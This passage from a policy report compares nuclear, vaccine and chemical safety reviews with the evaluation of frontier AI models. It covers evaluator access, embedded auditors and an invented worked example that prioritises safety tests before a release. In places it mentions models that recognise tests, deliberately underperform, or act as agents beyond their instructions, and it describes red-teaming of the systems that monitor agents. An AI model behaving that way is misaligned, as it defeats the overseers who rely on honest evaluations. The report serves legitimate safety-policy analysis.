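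Several researchers and campaigners want the EU to see more than those documents. In an open letter, three advocacy groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including test results and the computing power used in training. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues that access alone would still not reveal the judgments behind a safety claim, such as when a developer decided it had tested enough. She proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible but leave them to developers. For Astra, the classification might have covered the decision to give Apollo three days.

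Other critics doubt that the EU can act quickly enough, however much access it has. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher, says in ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* that the responsible unit in the AI Office needs "many more people and technical expertise". According to the same report, enforcement usually takes months or even years. The EU's cybersecurity agency tests the most important models itself, but it waited months for access because the United States had briefly blocked exports. An EU official admitted that this could happen again, and another said that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement.

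Fines may not hurry developers much either. According to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the maximum fine for poor safeguards is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Based on OpenAI's 2025 figures, its maximum fine would be a little under €400 million. The power to take a model off the European market is a much stronger threat, but officials were not considering using it.

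The panel's own rules add to the delay. Suppose members want a developer's documents before they vote on an alert, and the Commission gives the company 21 days to supply them. The AI Office can take 14 days to approve the request beforehand and another 14 to consider the alert afterward. That makes 49 days, not counting time for reading or voting. By comparison, Astra's rollout came 27 days after OpenAI's first warning.

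The panel could save most of that time by issuing an alert on public evidence and leaving the Commission to get the documents. OpenAI's warning of 7 August about Astra might have given the panel enough reason to suspect a risk. If the panel had voted within a week, the AI Office's two weeks would have ended on 28 August, six days before the rollout. An alert would not have stopped the release, and the Commission could not have finished an evaluation in six days. But before any customer had the model, the Commission could have asked OpenAI which tests were unfinished and why they could wait.

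## What the cases share, and where AI differs in data access and speed

The people who sorted open safety questions in the nine cases had very different evidence, deadlines and powers.

| Case | Who sorted | Labels | What they could see | Time they had | Could the decision be undone? | What became of deferred questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermi permit, 1956 | AEC, advised by the ACRS | Permit with a condition | The company's application | About seven months | AEC could refuse a licence but not move the plant | AEC licensed the reactor; a part added later caused a partial meltdown |
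| Reactor committee's list, 1972–81 | ACRS | Resolved or pending; later A to D | Data from applicants and regulator's staff | No deadline | Yes, but altering a built plant was costly | 12 of the first 22 resolved by 1977 |
| Scoring formula, 1983–99 | NRC staff | HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW, DROP | Plant data and rough risk estimates | About two staff-weeks per issue | Yes, if new information appeared | Issue 191 closed nearly 18 years after its target date |
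| Fukushima tiers, 2011 | NRC staff and commissioners | Tiers 1 to 3 | Task force findings and plant records | About six weeks for the full ranking | Yes; the NRC replaced its vent order | Several Tier 3 items ended without new requirements |
| NuScale, 2016–20 | ACRS | Focus areas | NuScale's analyses and the staff's drafts | About three and a half years | Hard after certification, except for excluded items | A new design settled the main ones by 2025 |
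| Janssen vaccine, 2021 | FDA, CDC and their advisers | Authorise, pause, warn, restrict | Trial data, injury reports, health records | 23 days to authorise; a ten-day pause | The authorisation, yes; injections, no | Agencies confirmed a rare disorder and later restricted the vaccine |
| Chemical testing, from 1977 | Interagency Testing Committee and EPA | Designated or recommended; later high or low priority | Published studies, incomplete company data | 12 months to start a test rule | EPA could restrict sales later | One solvent waited nearly 48 years for a draft risk evaluation |
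| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | High, Critical | Its own model and records | 27 days from warning to rollout | Access, yes; harm already done, no | Some tests unfinished at release |
| EU scientific panel, 2026 | Panel and AI Office | Qualified alert | Public evidence; confidential papers for three members | Two weeks to consider an alert | Commission can restrict a model | No alert announced by early December |

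### What recurs

The most urgent questions usually bypassed the ranking. The NRC sent plants a Bulletin or an Order instead of scoring the issue, and the vaccine agencies recommended a pause before any committee met. OpenAI paused some of its internal work with Astra within a day of its conclusion about Critical cyber ability.

This is sensible, but it means a priority list mostly holds questions that somebody once judged safe to defer for a while. The thermal shock case showed that someone has to check again whether they are still safe to defer. The question about the turbine at North Anna had a date for that check, but most deferred questions did not.

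Regulators also tended to use one label for two different reasons, as the NRC did with both HIGH and Tier 3. EPA's "high priority" can likewise mean either suspected harm or missing information. Adding a second word to each entry would fix most of this by separating issues that need an experiment ("high, uncertain") from those that need a repair ("high, dangerous").

Deferred questions also stayed open longer than planned. The NRC gave itself at most 30 months for its rule on long power failures and took about seven years. The Janssen pause, however, ended on the tenth day. New cases arrived daily, providing data faster than any reactor study could, but vaccinations had also stopped, so everyone involved wanted an answer. In the slow cases, plants kept running and solvents stayed on sale while the work continued.

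That can't be the whole explanation, since regulators halt an activity when they are already worried about it and would probably hurry anyway. Still, it is a reason to restrict an activity when deferring a question about it, and to lift the restriction only once the question is answered.

### Evaluators who work by agreement

Reactor reviewers can require companies to provide safety information, a power that most AI evaluators lack. A company that wants a licence must file its safety analysis with the NRC and answer the staff's questions. US rules also provide for inspections at the plant, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

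AI evaluators usually work under a contract with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these contracts as confidential and negotiated case by case. Evaluators also need the developer's goodwill to access its next model, which may discourage them from publishing bad news.

The law is starting to change this. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must use qualified independent evaluators if they can find them. But an evaluator whose questions go unanswered still cannot block the model's release.

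### What each level of access can settle

The access a developer gives determines which questions an evaluator can answer.

| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | Whether a particular attack gets a dangerous answer | What the model could do if someone got past its safeguards |
| Safeguards removed | Whether the model has a dangerous ability that its refusals or filters were hiding | Whether it is holding back; whether the safeguards work in practice |
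| Internal records, such as test logs and release decisions | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules | What happened in systems that nobody logged or sampled |
| Training data and staff | Whether the model saw the test questions in training; whether staff follow the written policy | Careful, organised deception |

The open questions about Astra require different levels of access. Evaluators needed only its outputs to measure how often it refused jailbreak prompts. Someone would have to search its training data to find out whether it had seen AISI's maths problems before. If Astra recognises a test but doesn't write that down, its outputs alone cannot show this. Evaluators might learn more from the model's internal calculations, which Brundage and colleagues want them to use when checking whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

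Some kinds of access mainly save work. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives each possible next token a probability. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues recommend showing evaluators these probabilities to reduce random error. Suppose a harmful command is ten tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.4. The chance of the whole command is:

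0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

An evaluator who sees only outputs would need about 29,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that command at least once. An evaluator who also has the probabilities can find how likely the command is with one calculation, although the result covers only that exact wording.

Brundage and colleagues combine access and time into four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** takes a few weeks to a few months. Evaluators test several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, but largely trust what the company tells them.
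- **Level 2** takes months. Evaluators repeat some of the company's own tests, read decision records and interview staff, so they can catch carelessness and selective reporting.
- **Level 3** takes years and lets evaluators examine anything, which should expose most concealment.
- **Level 4** is meant to detect deliberate deception, even by a company with great resources.

In January 2026 they considered level 1 the highest level of existing practice and level 4 infeasible. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. These are small sums for a leading AI developer, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to level 2.

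### Evaluators inside the company

Practice has changed since January. In March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An evaluator who could only send prompts to a finished model would have been unlikely to find them.

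That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. SecureBio, which has a lower tier of access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

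METR's right to publish resembles the arrangement for the ACRS since 1957. But Congress created the ACRS by law, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good security reasons for some limits. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its filters learns how to get past its safeguards, and a leak would give attackers that knowledge. A version of the model that never refuses could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on external access that even token probabilities can reveal details such as the model's size.

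Companies also worry about trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals. The same detail can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, which leads to disputes over redactions. Outside tests also take staff time and can delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies plenty of room to decline.

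The security argument is strongest for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the design of its filters. It is a poor reason to keep tests short, because much of the exposure comes from granting access at all, whether for three days or thirty. The main drawbacks of a longer test are the extra staff time and perhaps a later release.

Other industries share secrets with outsiders under strict conditions. When one company considers buying another, for example, a "clean team" may read confidential documents but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, with evaluators working at the company's offices or on its monitored computers. Anthropic has given METR office space and computers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In return for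 deep access, Anthropic expects evaluators to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about risks whose full details the company won't release.

### A six-month study and a seven-week lead

Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Nuclear reviews take months or years. The Hermes 2 review, one of the fastest, took about ten months to reach the final safety evaluation.

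New AI models also arrive quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that leading models on its capability index held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

Suppose a safety question needs a six-month study, such as a trial of whether a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. If each leader holds first place for seven weeks, the lead would change three times during the study. A developer that waits for the result would release a model that competitors have probably overtaken, while releasing sooner would make the study a follow-up study, even if it was planned for before release.

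The result may also apply less well to newer models. Suppose each new leading model has a 20 percent chance (an invented figure) of differing enough to invalidate the result. The chance that the result still holds after three such models is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

This overstates the problem for any one developer, because the seven-week figure covers the whole industry and a company may replace its own models less often. Customers can also keep using a model long after it loses first place, so a late result about it may still prevent harm.

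Long studies are most useful when they examine something that outlasts a single model, such as a monitoring method or a way of testing. The NRC did much the same when it handled a question once for many plants. Evaluators could do the long study on an existing model, then use the few days before a release to check whether the new model differs in ways that matter. To do this, they need to specify in the study which differences would invalidate its result. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions are no longer met.

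When time is short, evaluators should begin with results that could change a decision. France's national institute for AI evaluation gives similar advice in a paper that AISI summarizes.

A study also has to start early enough. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them, and some may never be released. If a risk begins with internal use, a test that ends the day before public release comes after the risk has begun.

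### Repeated tests, quick restrictions and published weights

AI evaluators have some advantages over reactor engineers. They can run the same test on a model thousands of times, with many copies working at once, while engineers can't put a thousand reactors through meltdowns to measure how often a safety system fails. If 30,000 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate in that test is probably below 1 in 10,000.

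That is much better evidence than regulators ever get on most reactor questions, but it has limits. If customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000 would still allow almost 1,000 failures a day. If the model recognises the test, more runs only measure more precisely how it behaves when tested.

Evaluators also need the developer's help to use this advantage. Brundage and colleagues list severe limits on how many prompts evaluators can send, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate earlier results.

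A developer can restrict a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, within hours. A reactor can shut down even faster, but repairs are slow. The larger strainers for issue 191 had to be installed one plant at a time, whereas an AI company can change a filter for every customer at once. Follow-up study is therefore safer for a hosted model than for most physical products, if someone notices the problem quickly.

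This advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that such models largely lack the safeguards a developer applies to a hosted service. Theft has much the same effect, since thieves can run the weights without the developer's filters.

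Publishing a model's weights is like choosing the site for the Fermi reactor, because no later finding can reverse it. Serious doubts about what the model could do without safeguards therefore need study before release. Later research can still help others prepare, for example by repairing software that the model can attack, but it cannot take the model away from people who have downloaded it.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

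Five of the nine cases are about reactors, so it matters whether reactors are a fair comparison for AI. Critics point out that AI is software with many uses, advances much faster than nuclear technology did, and comes mostly from private companies. People also disagree far more about its dangers.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the areas it identifies concern the early history of nuclear technology, rivalry between states, or international agreements, but one covers domestic safety regulation, including the NRC. Hatz accepts that nuclear technology and AI differ but argues that the comparison can still supply useful concepts, warn about approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

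This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that the resulting advice works. Hatz included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case or theory and drew recommendations from it, so her sample was less likely to include writers who thought the comparison was useless.

The critics' case is strongest against copying the NRC's calculations. The NRC's scoring formula needs an accident frequency, and nobody has a reliable one for AI misuse, partly because attackers change their methods when safeguards change. Testing also differs because AI models, unlike steel, can recognise a test.

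The argument is weaker against the lessons about sorting. EPA's work did not involve reactors, but it also had labels with two meanings and deferred questions that stayed open past their deadlines. Nine selected cases can't show how common these problems are, but they show that the problems also occur outside nuclear power.

The comparison is most likely to mislead about timing. Reviewers may have years before a new reactor starts up, but an AI company may already be using its model when the review begins.

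## A review queue for an advanced AI model, worked through

An AI developer plans to release a new model in three weeks and gives one team of outside evaluators 15 working days to test it. Customers will use the model on the developer's computers, and the company's own programmers already use it as an agent. The developer also wants to publish the weights of a smaller version four months after the release. Six safety questions are open. The developer, the model and all the numbers in this queue are invented to illustrate the method.

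Three weeks is short but realistic. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators often get less. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. So the team will rely mostly on tests it has already built.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decision depends on an evaluation before developing the evaluation. The two decisions here are whether to release the model to customers and whether to publish the smaller version's weights.

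### Sorting the six questions

| Question | Severity | Time to harm | What is known | Length of study | Can the developer undo the release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Filter bypass:** does a repair stop a prompt that gets past the misuse filters? | High | Days after release | The cause is clear and engineers have a repair | 1 day | Access, yes; harm already done, no |
| **Agent limits:** does the model exceed its instructions when it works alone? | High | Possible now, inside the company | Two unexplained incidents in the company's logs | 4 days | Access, yes; harm already done, no |
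| **Break-ins:** can it attack well-defended systems without help? | Very high | Days after release | It beats the last model on easy targets | 5 days | Access, yes; harm already done, no |
| **Medical advice:** is it less accurate in some languages? | Moderate | Weeks after release | The last model had this problem and early results look similar | 1 day | Mostly |
| **Laboratory help:** does it make dangerous work easier for beginners? | Extreme | Probably over a year | High scores on written tests, no laboratory evidence | Six months, with 2 days of the evaluators' time | Access, yes; answers already given, no |
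| **Published weights:** how easily can someone remove the smaller version's safeguards? | Very high | Days after publication | Almost nothing | 8 days | No |

The filter bypass needs action now. Engineers install the repair, and the evaluators only check that it works. The developer knows enough about the medical advice problem to decide on it soon. It can add a warning in the affected languages after the team confirms that the old results still apply.

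Agent limits and break-ins both need prior study because harm could come quickly and nobody understands either problem well. Agent limits are already urgent because the programmers are using the model. The developer therefore cuts its agents off from the internet on the first morning, an interim measure that takes none of the evaluators' time.

The question about laboratory help gets a follow-up study, with strict biology filters in the meantime. This is acceptable only if the filters work, so it depends on repairing the filter bypass. If the repair fails, the developer has no interim measure for the most severe question on the list and should hold the release.

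The question about published weights can wait until after the hosted release, but the study must finish before publication.

Before testing begins, the team and the developer also list which results would change the release. For example, one successful attack on a fully updated system would limit the cyber functions to vetted users. The 1956 Fermi permit did not include a list like this.

### Which test goes first?

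All six jobs would take 21 days of the evaluators' time. Leaving the published weights until later cuts the total to 13 days, but the team still has to decide the order of the other five jobs.

A standard scheduling rule is to divide the cost of a day's delay by the number of days a job takes, and to start with the job that has the highest result. Suppose one job has a delay cost of 6 units a day and takes three days, while another has a delay cost of 4 and takes one day. Dividing gives 2 for the long job and 4 for the short one, so the short job goes first. The total weighted delay is each job's daily cost multiplied by the day it finishes:

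- Short job first: (4 × 1) + (6 × 4) = 28
- Long job first: (6 × 3) + (4 × 4) = 34

The long job matters more, but doing the short job first halves the total delay, weighted by importance, from 12 to 6, because the long job then waits one day instead of the short job waiting three.

The NRC's scoring formula also compared what a fix achieved with what it cost, but here the scarce resource is the evaluators' time. The harm from delay is how much worse things get if an answer comes a day later, either because people are exposed to a danger for longer or because engineers have less time to make repairs.

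| Job | Cost of a day's delay | Evaluator days | Cost ÷ days | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check the filter repair | 8 | 1 | 8 | Day 1 |
| Set up the laboratory study | 12 | 2 | 6 | Days 2–3 |
| Test agent limits | 16 | 4 | 4 | Days 4–7 |
| Test break-ins | 10 | 5 | 2 | Days 8–12 |
| Review medical advice | 1 | 1 | 1 | Day 13 |
| Repeat failed tests and check the final version | | 2 | | Days 14–15 |
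| Test the published weights | | 8 | | After release, before publication |

Agent limits are more urgent to study than break-ins because the company is already using the agent, although a break-in could do more damage. The two spare days also matter because, as Charnock and colleagues warn, a model may change so much before release that evaluators test a different version from the one customers get.

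With only one week, the team would get halfway through testing agent limits and would not start on break-ins. No ordering rule can fix that, so the developer would have to delay or restrict the release.

### Why long studies must start early

The laboratory study takes six months but comes second in the schedule because the evaluators need only two days to design it and hire a laboratory. The laboratory then recruits beginners and runs the experiment. If the evaluators divided the delay cost by the study's roughly 130 working days instead of by their own two, the result would be about 0.09 and the study would go last.

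That would be a mistake, because the study does not keep the evaluators busy for 130 days. The schedule in the table has a total weighted delay of 289 units. Moving the set-up to the end raises this to 355.

In a six-month study, the ten days matter less than the danger that the next model will also bring short, urgent jobs and the set-up will move to the end of the queue again. Reserving some time for long studies in every round of testing would prevent this.

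Some of the evidence also has to come from the first days after release. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that if developers don't collect information about failures and exposure from the beginning, they may be unable to recover it later. In this example, the developer should start recording blocked biology requests before the first customer uses the model.

The researchers will also need the same model for six months, even if the developer replaces it after two. Charnock and colleagues favour giving evaluators stable access to superseded models, partly so that other researchers can repeat the tests.

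### When should the developer wait for a test?

Suppose the break-in test takes two weeks instead of one, and the developer must choose between waiting and releasing the model. There is a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw, which would cause 100 units of harm. The test finds 80 percent of such flaws. On the same scale, repairing a flaw counts as 5 units and each week of delay counts as 1.

The developer could also release the model to a few vetted customers during the test. This would lose 0.5 units of benefits a week and expose people to a tenth of the harm.

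| Choice | Delay or restriction | Expected harm | Expected repair | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 0 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Test first | 2 | 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1 | 0.05 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Restricted release during the test | 1 | 0.5 during the test, 1 afterwards | 0.2 | 2.7 |

Restricted release is the best option, followed by testing first and then releasing now. But if the chance of a flaw is only 1 percent, the developer should release now, because its total of 1 is lower than the 1.34 for restricted release and the 2.24 for testing first.

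If the other numbers stay the same, releasing now has the lowest expected loss when the chance of a flaw is below about 1.5 percent. Restricted release has the lowest expected loss from there up to 10 percent, and testing first does above 10 percent.

These figures assume that a flaw in a fully released model does all its damage before anyone can repair it. Some flaws are slower. Suppose only 20 of the 100 units of harm would come in the first two weeks. The developer could then release the model to everyone, run the test at the same time and repair any flaw it finds:

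0.05 × (0.8 × (20 + 5) + 0.2 × 100) = 2

That is less than for any of the other three choices. Follow-up study can therefore be the best option when harm builds slowly and a repair still works after release. If more than about 38 units of harm could occur in those two weeks, restricted release is the better choice.

A developer can't repair or restrict weights after publishing them, so the choice is between publishing now and testing first. Testing first is better if the chance of a flaw is above about 2.6 percent. In this example it is better however small the chance, because the team has four months to run an eight-day test and doesn't need to delay publication.

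Waiting for the laboratory study would cause a loss of 26 units from delay alone. If the possible harm is 1,000 units and the other numbers stay the same, the loss is 50 units from releasing without safeguards, 36.2 from waiting six months, and 28.2 from restricting access for those six months. This supports releasing the model with strict biology filters, provided the filters prevent nine-tenths of the harm.

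### The inputs nobody knows well

A developer can estimate the cost of delay from its expected sales, and engineers can estimate the cost of a repair. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a serious flaw, the harm it would do, or how much of that harm a restricted release would prevent.

The share of flaws that a test finds is also uncertain, but evaluators can measure it roughly. They could train ten versions of a model, each with one planted flaw, and not tell the testers what the flaws are. If the testers find eight, the best estimate is 80 percent, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 97 percent. At 44 percent, the expected loss from testing first is 4.9 units, barely less than from releasing now. Hidden flaws in a real model may also be harder to find than planted ones.

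The units also hide a conflict of interest. The developer bears much of the losses from delay, while most of the harm would fall on other people. A developer that counted only its own losses might release the model even if the full calculation favoured waiting.

### Rules for deferred questions

The example queue defers two questions until after the release. Each needs an owner, a deadline, a trigger that moves it up the queue, and a default that takes effect if the deadline passes without an answer.

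| Rule | Laboratory help | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | A named safety manager | A named safety manager |
| Deadline | Results seven months after release | Results two weeks before publication |
| Trigger for moving up | Someone finds a new way past the biology filters, or the model gains a feature for guiding laboratory work | The developer brings publication forward |
| Default if the deadline passes | Only vetted researchers get detailed biology answers | The weights stay unpublished |

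The owner should not also be responsible for launching the product. The EU Code makes a similar distinction, according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Executives who run research or products may manage a model's risks, but the executive who monitors how they do it must not run research or products.

Each deadline is for results, unlike EPA's old 12-month deadline for starting a test rule.

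A trigger matters because a deferred question can become urgent before its deadline, as thermal shock did. Under the Code, developers must report the foreseeable conditions in which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and must update their report to the AI Office if one of those conditions occurs.

The default that applies until a study is finished determines who loses from a delay. If it restricts some of the model's functions, the developer has a commercial reason to finish the study, much as the Janssen pause made everyone want a quick answer. A narrow default is more credible than a drastic one because a regulator or safety manager is more likely to restrict one function than to withdraw a popular model.

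The Code has parts of all four rules, but it mostly applies them to a model's risks as a whole, not to each unfinished study. Developers must restrict or withdraw a model if they judge its risks unacceptable, but a late study does not by itself trigger this. They must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will go on sale within a month. An older model could therefore lose its regular review while customers were still using it and a question about it remained open, although its developer would still have to report major changes.

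### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals give more guidance on when to test a model than on which question to test first. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes US federal legislation. It would apply to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on one model.

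| Proposal | What determines the order or depth of testing | What happens if a doubt remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Light tests at set points in development; a full assessment before sale | The developer holds, restricts or withdraws the model if the risk is unacceptable |
| Charnock and colleagues, 2026 | Deeper access for models with larger jumps in ability | More access or information can partly make up for a short test |
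| Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | How fast each part of the system changes | Auditors draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason |
| ARI, 2026 | Scheduled examinations, with extra ones after incidents or whistleblower reports | Development or deployment stops while a safeguard is in dispute |

The Code's light tests make good use of scarce time because many can be automated, and a worrying result leads to a deeper assessment. Its reporting rule is weaker. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send its full report up to 15 working days late if it first sends an interim one. The interim report must give the developer's reasons for going ahead but need not include all the test results, so customers could have the model for three weeks before the AI Office gets the full results.

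Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. Each new release or serious incident would prompt its own review, and automated systems would monitor the model's behaviour continuously. Under this arrangement, the evaluators in the worked queue would spend none of their 15 days on questions about the company's management.

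The proposals differ more over who should do the checking. Brundage and colleagues want independent private auditors, overseen by a body like the one that supervises US accounting firms, and would prefer that auditors not depend on payments from the companies they examine. ARI thinks no healthy market for such auditors exists yet, so it proposes that government examiners do all the work at first. Accredited private firms could join later, with developers' fees passing through a fund the regulator controls.

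ARI also distinguishes between checking that a developer follows its own safety rules, which private firms could eventually do, and checking that the rules are good enough, which only the government could do. The same division would suit deferred questions. An auditor can check whether a study met its deadline, but deciding whether the public should bear the risk in the meantime takes political as well as technical judgment.

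The government would need examiners with rare skills for this role, and ARI accepts that this would require special funding and hiring powers. Stopping a release during a dispute protects the public, but ARI's rule needs more detail because someone has to decide which disputes are serious enough. The plan sets a clearer limit for emergencies, when an order to stop lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

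Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a simpler power, under which a regulator could require more tests, safeguards or training before release if tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe. A power like this would make "hold for prior study" binding. Without it, the evaluators in the worked example can only recommend that the developer wait.

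### Does sorting give cover for release?

A well-organized queue can make a release look more thoroughly examined than it was. The developer can point out that every question has a category, an owner and a date, even though the most severe one has no answer. The Project on Government Oversight accused the NRC of using its lists in much the same way.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that relying on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, may create a false sense of safety because it cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified. A queue has the same limit, which is a reason to spend some of the spare time on open-ended testing.

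Sorting questions one at a time can also make a release look safer than it is. Suppose six questions like the one about break-ins each carry a 2 percent chance of a serious flaw. For each question alone, restricted release costs 1.68 units and testing first costs 2.48. But if the evaluators can run all six tests during the same two weeks, the delay counts only once. Testing first then costs 4.88 in total, compared with 5.08 for restricted release, so waiting is slightly better. A reviewer should therefore total the costs across all deferred questions before approving a release.

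The objection holds for a queue that the developer controls and keeps private. It is weaker if the developer publishes the queue before testing, states which results would stop the release, and later reports every missed deadline. Outsiders could then see when a question was moved to a more convenient category. Leaving the questions unsorted wouldn't stop the release either, and it would make the gaps harder to find.

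### What if nobody can estimate severity?

Ziosi and colleagues note that some AI risks, such as loss of control over a model, have no relevant historical data, and that others, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify. Exact scores can also create a false sense of precision. This is a serious problem for any method that multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity.

But the queue still works with fairly large errors. In the worked schedule, raising the laboratory study's delay cost from 12 to more than 16 would move it to first place. That would change little, because the first three jobs finish by day 7 in any order. The delay cost of break-ins would have to more than double before that test moved ahead of agent limits. Rough labels such as "moderate" and "very high", which the Code also allows, are often enough to put the work in a sensible order.

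The decision about whether to wait is much more sensitive to the estimate of harm. With a 5 percent chance of a flaw causing 100 units of harm, restricted release was the best of the original three choices. If the harm is 1,000 units, the expected loss is 12.2 units for testing first and 16.2 for restricted release, so the developer should wait. A tenfold error in the estimate is enough to change the decision, and one that large is easy to make for a danger that has never happened.

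When evaluators disagree that widely, they can run the calculation with both figures. If both lead to the same choice, the disagreement doesn't matter for this decision. Otherwise, the reviewer should usually choose the option that is easier to reverse. For a hosted model, that will often mean a short delay or a restricted release, because the developer can widen access later.
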